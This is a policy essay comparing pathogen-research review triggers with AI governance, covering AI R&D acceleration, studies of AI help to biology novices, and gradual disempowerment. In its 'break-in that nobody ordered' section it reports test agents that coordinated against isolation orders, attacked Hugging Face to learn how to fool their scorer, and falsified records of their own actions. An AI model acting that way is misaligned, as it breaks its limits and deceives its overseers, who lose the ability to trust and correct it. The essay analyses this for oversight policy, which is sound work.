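METR's estimate is very uncertain. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of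 it to AI assistance. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and by METR's calculation the unpublished version of that report implied a factor of 1.97. The measurement is too uncertain for anyone to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the exact position of the threshold looks rather unimportant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

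Anthropic's "observe or expect" and the 2024 pathogen policy's "reasonably anticipated" both allow a forecast to trigger action. But the pathogen standard was easier to meet because it required only a "non-trivial likelihood", a definition that the 2026 policy keeps for the phrase "has the potential". A company that "expects" a doubling presumably considers it more likely than not. If experts had put the chance of a dangerous result at one in five, the 2024 policy would have called for a review of the virologist's proposal, but the same chance of a doubling might not meet Anthropic's threshold.

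Outsiders can also check a virologist's forecast more easily than Anthropic's. A virologist's proposal describes an experiment that other virologists can assess. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models. METR's published estimate therefore makes Anthropic's forecast more credible but can't confirm it.

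The forecast also doesn't require Anthropic to stop its research. A scientist who anticipates a dangerous pathogen has to wait for a review or lose federal funding for the work. When Anthropic reaches its research threshold, GovAI explains, it commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a public roadmap for improving security and safeguards. One plan is to record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for threats. This is a reasonable response to an early warning.

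### Safety margins and repeated tests

One reply to continuous growth is to place the threshold below the level that anyone fears, as engineers do when they rate a bridge for less weight than it can bear. Suppose ability doubles every $d$ months, and it takes $T$ months to run the next test and put safeguards in place. If tests may also understate ability by a factor of $e$, then:

$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{feared level}}{e \times 2^{T/d}}$$

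If capability doubles every three months, tests run monthly and safeguards take two months to prepare, a model just below the threshold at one test could double in capability before safeguards are ready. The threshold therefore has to sit at half the feared level. If the tests might also miss half of a model's ability, it has to sit at a quarter.

The formula is useful mostly for showing what a developer would have to know. One input is the feared level on some scale, but no such scale exists for general ability. In a single domain, testers could use the success rate of novices in a simulated attack, though a percentage can't keep doubling and may rise suddenly, as it does in the 20-step task. The doubling time is also an extrapolation, and anyone who had relied on TasteVal's older 14-month trend in December 2025 would have left far too small a margin.

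Wide margins also cause false alarms. The suspension of tuberculosis projects in 2025 showed how much ordinary research a broad trigger can stop. A margin is easier to defend if crossing it first leads to closer testing, and work halts only at a higher level. Anthropic's research threshold works partly this way. METR calls it an early warning threshold, and judged that the July models might have crossed it but that the risk from them was low.

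More frequent tests allow a smaller margin. Developers could test at fixed intervals during training, and whenever they finish a stage of reinforcement learning, connect a powerful new tool or greatly increase the computation available to users. The tenfold-growth condition on the Wuhan grant also relied on measurements taken during the work.

Repeated tests also have weaknesses. Jaffe and Sherburn found that two of the strongest models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight tasks. They treated this as missing data, which is also the right choice for a safety test, because a refusal is not evidence of what the model could do if a user got around it. Changing the computation, the supporting software or the human baseline can also alter both a model's score and the apparent speed of progress. Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts, so it might have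 done considerably better with an equal budget.

Testers should evaluate a model with the strongest combination of tools and computation that a determined user could plausibly afford. They should repeat the test when that combination gets cheaper, even if the developer has not changed the model since release.

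## Can one trigger catch misuse, autonomous action and gradual social harm?

A single severity-based trigger can cover most of the ways an enhanced pathogen could cause harm, but not most of the ways general-purpose AI could. A virus may escape a laboratory because a worker tears a glove, or a terrorist may steal it. Either way, the result is an outbreak, and the number of deaths depends on much the same traits of the virus. This is why the US triggers did not have to specify how the pathogen would get out.

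AI can cause harm in more varied ways than enhanced pathogens can. In misuse, a person deliberately causes harm with a model's help. In autonomous behavior, an AI system does something harmful that nobody asked it to do. Structural effects build up across society as AI is widely used, and nobody can trace them to one event. An engineered epidemic, a break-in by AI agents and a slow loss of political influence have no common scale of severity, and the last may never produce an event to measure.

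### When AI helps someone start an outbreak

The comparison with pathogens works best when someone misuses AI to make one, because the severity then depends on the pathogen. A virus that infects most of the world and kills 1% of those infected does the same damage whether its maker learned the method from a professor or a chatbot.

An experiment that enhances a virus can create a new danger, so reviewers can begin with the virus. A language model creates no virus, but it may increase the number of people able to make one, and so the likelihood of a pandemic. A trigger based only on the worst possible result would cover every model that can discuss virology, because that result is always a pandemic. Company thresholds for biological weapons therefore depend on how much a model helps someone make them, which affects how likely an attack is.

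Companies have had to act without a firm answer to this question. Anthropic says it first used level 3 safeguards, for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, as a precaution because the model was doing better on its tests. The NSABB reasoned similarly in 2016, when it considered an uncertain risk of a pandemic enough to justify a review.

### From test results to expected deaths

Converting the result of a simulated attack into a death toll requires several further estimates. Righetti's (2025) GovAI report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, attempts all of them for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. The scenario excludes governments, larger groups and weapons such as anthrax.

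Righetti divides potential attackers into biologists with a laboratory PhD, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else with enough money to try. With $g$ standing for each group, the model is roughly:

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = \sum_g (A_g \times L_g \times O_g \times R_g) \times E \times D$$

$A$ is the number of people in the group, $L$ is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, and $O$ is the share of those who could also complete the rest of the plan without getting caught. $R$ is the share who would try in a given year. $E$ is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which Righetti puts at about 20%, and $D$ is the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million (range 100,000 to 10 million).

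The main scenario assumes that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and gives satisfactory help with planning an attack. The number of people able to carry one out then rises from 89,000 to 981,000. Righetti also assumes that more people would try if they knew they were more likely to succeed.

| Scenario, before any safeguards | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Righetti's estimate of yearly deaths | Reviewers' estimate of yearly deaths |
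|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| AI helps with laboratory skills and planning | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |
| AI also helps to identify new viruses | 1.3% (0.17% to 15%) | 52,000 (4,000 to 985,000) | 68,000 (3,000 to 1.1 million), biosecurity experts only |

The ranges in brackets cover 90% of the simulated or estimated outcomes. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths in the main scenario at about $100 billion a year and concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But Righetti multiplies the harm by its probability, which OpenAI's definition does not do. At a 1% yearly chance, such an epidemic would occur in about one year in 100 and might kill millions of people.

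The central estimates are also medians, and their ranges extend much further upward than downward. Righetti often assumes that uncertain quantities follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. If the 14,000 estimate has that shape, its average is about 58,000. A regulator worried about rare disasters should probably pay more attention to the average, because the median barely reflects the worst cases.

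Eleven people reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Five were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, and six were subject-matter experts, including Rocco Casagrande, who had presented Gryphon's study of altered viruses in 2016. The reviewers' medians were close to Righetti's, but they had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have influenced their estimates. The agreement is also weaker than it looks, because in the main scenario the median expert expected yearly deaths to rise by 2,000, from 5,000 to 7,000, while Righetti expected a rise of 12,000. Some reviewers' ranges for the same quantity did not overlap.

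The hardest number to estimate is $R$, the share of people who would try. Gryphon avoided it by starting its model of deliberate attacks with people already infected. Righetti estimates it from records of other rare violence, such as plots to assassinate US presidents, and from surveys of experts and forecasters. The result is guesswork, as Righetti largely concedes, but it strongly affects expected deaths. If AI raised science graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% and changed nothing else, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one in a million of them also tried each year, the figure would exceed 100,000. Righetti multiplies the success rate by $R$, so a company that tests only what its AI model can do measures just one of the two.

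### Does AI help novices in practice?

Righetti's higher estimates apply only if AI gives novices a lot of help, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* disputed that it was doing so. This 2024 review by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues found the published research thin. A widely cited classroom exercise had suggested that chatbots would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it did not compare chatbots with ordinary internet search. Two larger studies made that comparison, one by the research organization RAND with 45 participants and one by OpenAI with 100, and neither found a statistically significant advantage from AI.

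Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. That was a fair reading of the evidence, though a study with 45 participants can easily miss a modest effect. They also pointed out that getting information is only an early step toward an attack, and recommended that researchers analyze the whole chain, from intention to release. Righetti's model is an attempt to do so.

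A much better test followed in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. They spent eight weeks on tasks that together modeled part of the work of making a virus. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it.

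Righetti, a co-author of the trial, had set the threshold for concern at a gain of 10 percentage points. The trial found a loss of 1.4 points, but so few people finished that this estimate is imprecise. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is a success rate about 2.6 times as high with AI, or a gain of almost 11 points. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

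AI has helped novices far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, reconciles the two results by concluding that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and that physical laboratory work remains a substantial barrier.

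Researchers disagree about how long that barrier will last. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks for the biosecurity organization SecureBio, together with RAND. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 participants with AI as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed for lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. The success rate at the manual step could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%, and bad advice from the models caused some of the failures.

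They add that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. Their SecureBio colleagues go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), arguing that society should not rely on laboratory inexperience for its security. Neither article reports a new trial of novices, so the larger benefit is still a prediction. But the existing trial tested models from mid-2025, so it offers little reassurance about the models of December 2026. Its results appeared in February, about six months after the last participant left the laboratory.

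Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, it includes five case studies of researchers whose biological work could have aided weapons development. The trials had concentrated on novices rather than researchers like these, whose intentions were also unclear. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports Anthropic's explanation that work on a new vaccine can look much like work on a weapon. The company banned accounts anyway because of the possible consequences.

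Such cases may eventually help estimate $R$, since AI companies can see some attempts that would never reach a police record. But counting would-be attackers would take much more evidence than one ambiguous vaccine project.

Most AI misuse does not involve pathogens. Anthropic's report also covers scams, surveillance, influence operations and cyberattacks, and a severity test borrowed from biology does not work for these. If criminals used AI to steal $100 each from 20 million people, they would take $2 billion, twice the threshold in California's law. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk would cover the thefts only if they counted as a single incident.

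### A break-in that nobody ordered

A pathogen evolves without planning, and it can adapt to laboratory cells in ways that mislead researchers about its behavior in people. Unlike a pathogen, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision) can recognize a test and try to find out how researchers will score it.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system planning and carrying out such an attack. OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported their findings that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work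 in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports, including Platformer's, had said instead that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the group, and together the agents reached goals that none could have reached alone. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

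The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, did much of the reading with AI tools they describe as often unreliable, and may have missed some activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says no undisclosed removal was important to its conclusions. The evidence for large-scale coordination is still strong because the investigators had the messages themselves.

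For oversight, the agents' motive may matter as much as the damage. They were apparently trying to influence the test result, a possibility that a reviewer testing a virus doesn't have to consider, and some of them altered the kind of record that a human reviewer would later read. Testing one agent at a time also would not have shown what 700 could do together. A capability threshold relies on test results, so behavior of this kind weakens a developer's evidence about whether its model has crossed one.

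### Warnings below the threshold

Nobody is known to have died in the Hugging Face incident. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Hugging Face itself found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The known harm was therefore far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, let alone the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

OpenAI nevertheless called the break-in a "warning shot", the Los Angeles Times reported in November in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. California claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) had used the same phrase in July and warned that hospitals, utilities and banks could face greater risk as more capable systems become available.

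A trigger that waits for catastrophic harm can miss the events that warn of one. How much this matters depends on how often smaller incidents come first and whether anyone notices them. Suppose each serious incident has a chance $c$ of becoming a catastrophe, and people notice a share $v$ of the incidents that do not. If incidents are independent, the chance that a catastrophe comes before any noticed warning is:

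$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)\,v}$$

In a hypothetical case where one incident in 100 becomes a catastrophe and people notice 90% of the others, the chance of getting no warning before the first catastrophe is about 1%. If they notice only 5%, the chance rises to 17%. A regulator who relies on warnings therefore needs incidents to be visible.

Detecting incidents is already a problem. Axios cites a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI had not noticed a hack that lasted for days. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators but writing in a personal capacity, worries that the next incident will be harder to see. The July agents made little effort to hide from people because they were focused on the automatic scorer. A future group that tried to deceive its human overseers could hide its actions better, so this may be the last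 clear warning.

Cotra also writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. That is hard to assess because nobody has a way to measure how close an incident comes to a takeover. The narrower concern about concealment has better support, because the investigators found agents working on ways to alter their own records.

Skeptics doubt how much the warning should count. An article in Lawfare accepts that something real happened but argues that OpenAI turned a crisis into publicity for the power of its products. It uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise them. This is a good reason not to let a company decide which of its accidents are significant, but it doesn't justify ignoring an attack that outsiders have examined.

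Severity would also be the wrong test for an incident like this, because the harm depends partly on luck. The same behavior aimed at a hospital might have killed people. A better trigger would be the behavior itself, such as agents attacking an outside system, coordinating despite orders to work alone, or falsifying their records. California has a partial version of this trigger, a duty to report certain deceptions by a model.

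The pathogen rules contain a similar idea. Under the 2026 policy, an unexpectedly dangerous trait in a virus is enough to trigger the duty to stop and report, even if the virus never leaves its container. The 2014 funding pause likewise followed laboratory lapses that involved no enhanced pathogens.

METR wants independent investigations of serious misbehavior by AI agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions investigators would try to answer, such as whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training reinforced the behavior. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Because an inquiry doesn't have to stop other work, a regulator could set a fairly low trigger for it and accept some false alarms.

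A trigger based on capability might also have applied. According to Platformer, safety experts thought the incident showed that OpenAI's models had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, at which the company's framework requires safeguards during development. If they were right, the incident revealed a capability that testing was supposed to detect beforehand.

### Harm without an event

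Structural effects are the hardest to fit into a severity-based trigger, because the harm may not occur at any identifiable moment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, makes the best-known case for taking these effects seriously, arguing that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling.

The argument is that large institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Ordinary people therefore have some influence even where their formal rights are weak, since they can strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in most of these roles, institutions will need them less.

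Competition then makes the process hard to stop. A company that keeps human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind a rival that has automated its army. Each of these decisions can make sense for the person making it. People who lose economic influence also find it harder to win political battles, including those over AI regulation. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent.

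The main question is whether people can keep power through law and ownership once their work is no longer needed. Retired people offer some hope, because few of them work, yet they vote, own property and have considerable political influence in many countries. But they live in societies that still depend on other people's work, and they share interests with those people. Nobody has seen a society in which almost no one's labor is needed, so retired people are weak evidence either way.

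*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes from "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe comes from one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms, including manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse. Investigators might then blame the shock, although the earlier damage had made it fatal.

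Yearly reviews could miss such a decline. Suppose some measure of a society's resilience falls by 5% a year. After ten years it has lost 40%:

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

A regulator who acted only when the measure fell by 10% in a single year would never act. Comparing each year with a fixed starting point would solve that problem, as a fixed baseline does for AI models, but it would not show who or what caused the decline.

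Both arguments are about what could happen, and neither is evidence that it is happening. They do show that a harm can be enormous without meeting a test that counts deaths in one incident.

### Young workers and the problem of attribution

Employment is one of the few possible structural effects of AI with good statistics, yet economists still disagree about how AI has affected it. In their August 2026 study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that US employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

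The Banque de France reported a similar split in October 2026, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*. Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that youth hiring in Canada had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI.

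The Canadian result shows why a fall in hiring doesn't speak for itself. To isolate the effect of AI, economists can compare the change in exposed jobs with the change in other jobs:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \text{change in exposed jobs} - \text{change in other jobs}$$

If hiring fell by 20% in jobs exposed to AI and by 15% in other jobs, AI could account for the 5-point difference, and something else probably caused the other 15 points. Even the 5-point difference might not be due to AI. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when interest rates were rising rapidly, which may have hurt software companies more than hospitals or restaurants. Researchers can adjust for such differences, but they have to decide which ones matter, and honest researchers who decide differently can reach different answers.

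Even if economists agreed on how many jobs young people had lost to AI, a regulator would still have to connect those losses to a particular model or company before a trigger could apply. An employer may use several models, switch between them and reorganize the office at the same time. If 20 developers each contributed a twentieth of a serious harm, reviewers might find nothing alarming about any one of them. A virologist's proposal doesn't raise this problem, because reviewers can ask what one experiment would produce.

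The American AI laws define catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident, so they mostly avoid the question of gradual harm. The U.S. government's 2026 pathogen policy also requires "an event", though it lets officials add up harms across sectors. If a crop disease escaped, officials could combine the losses to farms, exporters and hotels, which would all have the same cause. Structural harm from AI has many causes and perhaps no identifiable beginning, so a test based on a single event may miss it.

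The EU's definition of systemic risk mentions harm to society as a whole and does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so in principle it could cover a gradual loss of jobs or influence. But neither is among the four risks that the EU's code of practice requires developers to consider.

### Leaving slow harms to other rules

One could reply that severity-based triggers don't need to catch slow harms, because other parts of the law deal with them. Governments already have unemployment insurance, taxes, competition law and election rules, which they can change as evidence comes in. If they misjudge youth employment in 2026, they can still correct the mistake in 2028, but they could not undo a pandemic that way.

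Adding structural effects to the trigger could also make it too broad. Almost any useful AI model will change somebody's job, so a rule that covered gradual economic harm would require review of nearly all of them, much as the 2025 order covered tuberculosis research. Wang and colleagues prefer rules on the use of AI, which are better suited to an employer that wants to replace its trainees with AI.

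This reply is convincing for harms that remain reversible. It is less convincing for gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues expect that process to weaken the voters and institutions that would have to correct it. By the time the evidence was clear, few people might have the power to act on it.

But even if they are right, a pre-release review of one model is a poor remedy. The danger would come from thousands of decisions by employers and governments, most of them made after release. A regulator would do better to track a few national measures, such as the share of income that goes to wages or the share of government revenue that depends on workers, against a fixed starting point. A large enough change could trigger a public inquiry into policy, without anyone first having to prove which model caused it.

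## Can review come before the work when AI is privately funded and widely used?

Governments can require a review before a private company trains or releases an AI model, but they need a law to do it. The US pathogen policies are a poor template for that law because they are conditions on federal money, and private investors pay for most advanced AI. People would also lose far more if a review stopped an AI model by mistake than if it stopped a virus experiment by mistake. On the other hand, a late review is less useful for AI than for pathogens, because companies build models to release them.

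### The power of federal money

An agency can refuse to pay for research unless the researcher follows its rules. This let the White House keep rewriting the triggers for pathogen review without asking Congress to define a dangerous pathogen.

The U.S. government concedes in the first footnote of its July 2026 policy that stopping all such research requires "additional statutory action", and it leaves privately funded work for a working group to explore.

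In December 2022, Congress told the White House to set a policy for reviewing research on enhanced pathogens. Epstein points out that the law could have covered such research whoever paid for it, but Congress limited the law to federally funded work.

Private money has already funded some alarming biological research. NDU WMD Center's *Private sector research could pose a pandemic risk* gives the example of Canadian academics who announced in 2018 that they had synthesized horsepox, which is closely related to smallpox and no longer exists in nature. The pharmaceutical industry funded the work, which was an attempt to make a vaccine.

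In Undark's interview *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic* (2024), Epstein was unsure whether any company was enhancing pandemic pathogens, but wanted doing so without oversight to be a crime. Keeping a barrel of anthrax in a basement without permission is already a crime, so a worried neighbor can call the police. But if the neighbor reported private work on a pandemic pathogen that no law covered, the police would have no crime to investigate.

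Private funding is the norm in AI. Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* puts private investment in American AI at nearly $110 billion in 2024. A condition on research grants would reach university laboratories but hardly any of the companies that build the most capable models. The government could also attach conditions to its contracts for AI services, but a company with plenty of other customers could turn the contract down, while a virologist who depends on NIH grants has to accept the conditions attached to them.

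### A law that binds private laboratories

The select agent rules already bind private laboratories. The Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces them, covers more than 80 organisms and toxins. The federal regulation *§ 73.7 Registration and related security risk assessments*, published in eCFR, forbids any individual or entity to possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a registration certificate, with some exemptions. The eCFR definition of "entity" includes companies and sole proprietorships. The Federal Select Agent Program classed 17% of the 230 organizations registered in 2024 as commercial and another 5% as private, about 50 in total.

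*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examines what AI regulators could learn from the program. A laboratory must pass an inspection before it can register, and the FBI checks the backgrounds of the people who will handle the agents. Inspectors return every three years to decide whether to renew the registration, and at least once in between, often unannounced. A few kinds of experiment need separate approval, including some that would make a listed organism resistant to drugs.

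From 2014 to 2021, the program received 113 requests about experiments that might need this approval. Twenty did need it, and the program denied eight. Between 2003 and 2016, it also suspended or revoked the registrations of 10 organizations. About 300 organizations were registered at the end of that period.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the program has probably made research safer. The eight denials are decent evidence of this because they stopped particular experiments before they began. The suspensions show that the program enforces its rules, but not how many accidents that enforcement prevented. The paper also relies on interviews with three former officials of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the program. All three thought registration worked, though one, who had since moved to a laboratory the program inspects, said a researcher there faced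 a wait of about a year.

The program's main weakness is that it covers an enhanced pathogen only if regulators have already named or described it on a list, as they have for certain combinations of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses. The United States therefore has only a funding condition, not a binding law, for most new dangers, which worry biosecurity experts more than the known ones.

Canada shows that a law can cover pathogen research regardless of who funds it. Its laboratories need a license to work with human pathogens, and research laboratories must also submit a plan for controlling the risks, including those of enhanced pathogens. Canada applies stricter rules to a list of especially dangerous agents, but these account for only 0.2% of the work it regulates.

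The gap in American coverage thus results from a legal choice, not from the nature of pathogens. Whether to cover private AI developers is also a legal choice. California, New York and the EU already impose duties on them, and a legislature that can require a company to publish a safety framework could in principle require it to get approval before training a model.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest a license that would apply during development, but only to the highest-risk models, partly because somebody could steal a dangerous model before its release. The later Hugging Face break-in is another reason to license during development, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Anderson-Samways and Acharya would combine checklists for known dangers with case-by-case judgment for uncertain ones, and slow or pause development if nobody could make that judgment reliably.

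They also expect problems. Governments have struggled to hire AI experts, who can earn much more in industry. Officials may prefer even an inadequate checklist to using their own judgment, because they can blame a laboratory that fails to follow the list but would have to answer for a bad decision themselves. Surprise inspections may be less useful for AI, since a company can train its model to do well on a known test long before an inspector arrives.

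Still, registration has an advantage that the paper doesn't discuss. It applies to a laboratory and the agents it works with, so most experiments can go ahead without a separate review. A license for AI developers could work similarly, avoiding a 90-day wait for every new model. The difficulty would be deciding which changes to a model were large enough to need separate approval.

A law is also harder to correct than a grant condition. Epstein told Undark that legislation is "a pretty blunt instrument", because only another law can change it and Congress rarely has the technical expertise to get the details right. In a 2025 article, Epstein recommended leaving to agency regulations any details that may need updating. This applies even more to AI, where a fixed compute threshold can become outdated within a few years.

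Even without a new law, liability insurance might put some pressure on private laboratories to work safely. People outside an institution who are harmed by its research may be able to sue, so its insurer has a reason to ask about safety. But a pandemic could cost far more than any laboratory or insurer could pay, and the threat of a lawsuit gives them little reason to prevent damage beyond what they could pay.

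### What a halt costs

The original argument for a severity-based trigger was that a needless review does little harm compared with a pandemic. This is roughly true of pathogen research. Suspending 40 projects in 2025 seriously hurt the scientists involved and may delay treatments for tuberculosis, but few other people would have noticed at the time. By contrast, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Withdrawing a model that many of them relied on would disrupt schools, offices and software within hours.

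The cost of a halt affects how much reviewers need to know about likelihood. If a halt would certainly prevent a catastrophe, it is worth its cost when the chance of that catastrophe is greater than:

$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of the halt}}{\text{cost of the catastrophe}}$$

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If halting 40 experiments costs $40 million, the halt is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above 4 in a million. If halting an AI service costs a billion users $10 each, or $10 billion in total, the probability has to exceed 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented, but they show why reviewers can stop a virus experiment without knowing much about how likely it is to cause a disaster, while anyone who wants to switch off a popular AI service needs a better estimate.

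The comparison is unfair in one respect, because it compares halting future research with withdrawing a service that people already use. The pathogen rules apply before the work begins. A similar rule for AI would delay the next model while users kept the current one, so they would go without only the improvements, and only until the delay ended. That could still be a serious loss if the new model would have sped up medical research, but it would be much smaller than the loss from withdrawing a model after release.

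A developer could try to preserve more of a model's benefits by withholding only the dangerous ability, but that ability is often the useful one. A model that can work out why a laboratory experiment failed would help a vaccine developer and a would-be attacker in much the same way.

Pathogen research has this problem too, since scientists study drug resistance to treat resistant infections. But a virologist's project is usually easier to divide. The health department, for example, funded only part of the third P3CO proposal. An AI developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but the model may still have the ability, and a determined user may find a way to use it.

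### The "No Blue Sky" principle

For years, the pathogen rules included a principle, which Epstein calls "No Blue Sky", that researchers should not build a pathogen that would be very unlikely to arise otherwise. This made it easier to judge whether an experiment was worth its risk. Studying a virus that might evolve naturally could help people prepare for it, but if the virus would never exist without the experiment, the main danger to prepare for is an accident during the experiment.

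The 2013 framework for H5N1 required that the virus could evolve naturally, and in 2016 the NSABB wanted scientific evidence of this. The 2017 guidance instead required the pathogen to be "a credible source of a potential future human pandemic", which also covered pandemics that people might start.

The 2024 policy then dropped the principle while keeping the others almost unchanged. Epstein considers it the most important of them and finds its removal hard to explain. The policy still required the benefits of the research to justify its risks, and an experiment on a purely speculative pathogen would often have failed that test. But Epstein worries that a researcher could now argue that basic knowledge might someday prove valuable enough to justify almost any risk, which nobody can disprove in advance.

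The 2026 policy doesn't restore the principle, but the new review body could when it writes its criteria. Restoring it is less urgent because the outright ban applies even to dangerous pathogens that might arise naturally.

The principle has no clear counterpart for AI, because no AI model arises naturally. Applied literally, it would rule out every model. Under a looser version, reviewers would consider whether somebody else is likely to build the same model anyway. Anthropic reasons somewhat like this when it argues that if a careful developer stops, only careless ones may be left developing AI.

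But this version could easily encourage the behavior it was supposed to prevent. Influenza viruses mutate regardless of what virologists decide, whereas AI companies watch one another closely. If two companies each justify a dangerous model by pointing to the other's plans, both may build models that neither would have built otherwise.

The principle might still be useful in a small part of AI research. Suppose a team wants to train a model to deceive its users in order to test ways of detecting deception. A reviewer could ask whether ordinary training might plausibly produce the same kind of deception. If not, the experiment would create a danger, and researchers would learn little from it about the models that companies actually build. But the benefits of most AI development come from using the model, not from preparing for a similar one.

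### Release and recall

A laboratory that works with a dangerous virus uses sealed rooms and protective suits to keep the chance of a release, P(released) in the formula for expected harm, small. For an AI model that a company plans to sell, P(released) is close to 100% from the start, so safety depends on what people can do with the model once they have it.

How a company releases a model affects how much control it keeps afterwards. If it keeps the model on its own computers and lets people send requests, it can filter those requests, ban users or withdraw the model. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, anyone can download a copy and run it privately. The company can then take down the download page, but it can't delete the copies or stop people from modifying them.

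Nobody can recall an escaped virus either, but an outbreak may die out if health workers isolate infected people or enough of the population becomes immune. A file doesn't weaken as it spreads, and people can store it for years before anyone misuses it.

Published AI model weights cannot be recalled. They are more like the H5N1 papers of 2011 than the viruses those papers described, because the papers' details also could not be taken back once *Science* and *Nature* had printed them.

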